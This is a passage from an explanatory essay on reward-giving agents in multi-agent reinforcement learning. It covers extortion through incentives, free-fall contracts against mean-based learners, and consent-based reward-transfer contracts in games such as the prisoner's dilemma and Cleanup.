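| Free incentive | 2 | −1 | 0 |

A free incentive is the extorter's most profitable tool, and it leaves the partner's owner 1 per round worse off than mutual defection would. Under a full charge, the channel is less profitable than the game's own moves, so an extorter with both options would threaten to defect instead. Charging for incentives therefore removes the extra power that a free channel gives the extorter, but not the power it already had. However, even a fully charged incentive works on a learner that considers only the current round, whereas a threat to defect next round does not.

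Charging the giver for the rewards it sends can also make the division more unequal. A giver that can send rewards for free has no reason to limit them, so the recipient's training reward may rise well above what it would get without the channel. A charged giver keeps whatever it doesn't send, so it has a reason to lower its offer until the recipient barely benefits. If payments have real value, the recipient's owner loses out from these low offers.

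### Taking the reward away

Once a learner depends on a reward, the giver can stop sending it and still benefit from the learner's cooperation until the learner adapts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that has come to cooperate with a defector gets −3 per round when the incentive ends. It could get −2 by defecting, but it needs time to relearn that. In the exact-gradient model that Yang and colleagues analyse, with the learning rate and discount factor of their experiments, the probability of cooperation falls by 0.1 per update, so a learner that always cooperated would need ten updates to return to defecting.

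A learner that has almost stopped exploring can keep repeating a losing action for longer. In Escape Room, one such learner kept pulling the lever after the incentives no longer covered its loss. The LIO agent had not planned this, since it doesn't look that far ahead.

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) show in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* that a giver can also plan such a withdrawal. They study a principal who pays an agent for successful work out of the principal's own reward. In their example, a success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent can make no effort, which always fails; a moderate effort, which costs it 1/6 and succeeds half the time; or a full effort, which costs it 1/2 and always succeeds.

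If the payment for success never changes, the principal can earn at most 1/3 per step. It can do so by paying slightly more than 1/3, which leads to moderate effort, or slightly more than 2/3, which leads to full effort. But suppose the agent is a mean-based learner, which chooses whatever has done best on average so far. The principal can then pay slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the interaction and nothing after that:

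| | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's effort | Full | Moderate | |
| Principal's reward per step | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Agent's reward per step | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

When the payments stop, both levels of effort have a better record than doing nothing. Full effort costs more, so its record worsens faster and the agent switches to moderate effort. The agent keeps working without pay until the end, when it has lost everything it earned in the first half. The principal has earned a quarter more than it could with a steady payment. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract and prove that, in this kind of setting, no other sequence of payments earns the principal more against such a learner.

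The agent averages 0, the same as if it had done nothing throughout, so the payments leave it no worse off, provided they have value. If they were invented rewards, its owner would have lost an average of 1/3 per step and received nothing in return.

In this example, charging the principal for incentives makes this tactic worthwhile. A principal with free incentives would get 1 per step by rewarding full effort forever. At a charge rate c, steady payment for full effort brings it 1 − 2c/3, while stopping halfway brings 3/4 − c/3, so stopping is better only when c is above 3/4. A charge also reduces what a giver loses by carrying out a threat to withdraw. If the giver in the prisoner's dilemma stops paying 1.1 and its partner goes back to defecting, the giver loses 2 per round with a free incentive but only 0.9 under a full charge. These calculations extend the published examples, and no experiment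 here has checked them with learning givers.

Guruganesh and colleagues show that the tactic gains the principal nothing against learners with no swap regret. Such a learner could not have done better by always replacing one particular action with another. In the example, an agent that checked for such replacements would notice that doing nothing beats moderate effort throughout the second half. The principal also has to know roughly how long the interaction will last, because even mild uncertainty about this greatly reduces its advantage. The tactic isn't always harmful, since in some settings both sides do better with a free-fall contract than with the best steady one.

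### Letting the recipient refuse

A charge limits exploitation by changing what the giver gains from making an offer. Another approach is to let the recipient refuse the offer. LIO's recipients cannot do this, because the algorithm adds every incentive to their reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how it judges the other agents' behaviour.

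An option to refuse would not help an agent that judges offers by its training reward. In the one-sided prisoner's dilemma, the agent would accept an incentive of 1.1 because accepting gives it a training reward of −1.9 and refusing gives it −2. An agent that judged the offer by environment reward would refuse, because accepting gives it −3 and refusing gives it −2. But it would also refuse an incentive paid in money, even though accepting would benefit its owner. A useful rule has to count environment reward plus whatever part of the incentive the owner can use.

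In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) require every agent's consent to reward transfers. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that says how much reward the agents will transfer to each other in each situation. The contract can also include a payment for signing. All transfers are budget-balanced. If every agent accepts, the contract applies for the whole episode; otherwise, they play the original game.

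In their prisoner's dilemma example, which uses Yang and colleagues' payoffs, a defector must pay a cooperator 1.5. If only one agent defects, both end up with −1.5. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does, and both get −1, which is better than the −2 they would get without a contract. Because the contract binds both sides, it also gives the proposer a reason to cooperate, unlike the incentive from a single LIO agent.

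Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent makes the proposals and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, the agents always maximise their total reward in subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out. The proof relies on contracts that require a very large payment from anyone who departs from the best joint plan. The other agents accept as long as they do no worse than without the contract.

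This protects them from loss but gives them no share of the gain. The proposer can set the signing payment so high that the others are indifferent between accepting and refusing. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents would cooperate and the second agent would make a signing payment worth 1 per round, leaving the proposer with 0 and the other agent with −2. The proposer does as well as a LIO agent that exploits its partner with free incentives, but the partner's total from the environment and the settled transfer is −2 instead of −3.

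Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward at every group size, while agents that could only send gifts did little better than mutual defection. In larger games such as Cleanup, standard training often settled on poor contracts because agents had not yet learned how to behave under good ones. The researchers therefore trained agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then let them learn what to propose and accept. With this method, contracts produced more total reward than gifts in almost every game, except Harvest with two agents, who had enough apples not to get in each other's way.

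The experiments measured total reward, not how the agents divided it. They also allowed only simple contracts with one adjustable number, such as a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent clears, so a proposer had much less room to take the whole gain than in the theorem. Christoffersen and colleagues note that designers who want fair outcomes may have to limit transfers in this way, which could reduce total reward.

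### When consent fails to protect

The value of a right to refuse depends on what happens after a refusal. An agent that can make that outcome worse can get its partner to agree to almost anything, because agreeing becomes the partner's best remaining option. The agent might threaten a penalty or commit in advance to competing aggressively, like the firm in Jackson and Wilkie's example.

Contracts can also have this effect when more than one agent may propose them. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that an agent can use an early contract to steer the game into a position where it would do well by rejecting a later one, so the next proposer has to offer it more. The agents may also end up with less in total, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the contract makes one agent cooperate while the other defects. The best total is therefore guaranteed only if one agent has the sole right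 to propose, and that agent can keep the whole gain.

Consent also requires that an agent can predict what it is agreeing to. A learner that has never played under a contract cannot reliably estimate the contract's value, so Christoffersen and colleagues first trained agents under random contracts. Experience may also mislead a learner. The agent in the free-fall example could have stopped working at any moment, but the earlier payments had led it to overvalue unpaid work. A contract with fixed terms would have helped it more than the freedom to leave, because the principal could not have stopped paying halfway.

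Finally, everyone affected by a contract has to be asked to agree to it. Christoffersen and colleagues give every agent in the game a veto, so two agents cannot make a contract at the expense of a third agent in the game. People and agents outside the game have no veto, and even the agents' veto was weaker during training. To make exploration easier, the researchers counted the decisions of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, so in a group of eight, the other five had no say in whether a given contract took effect.
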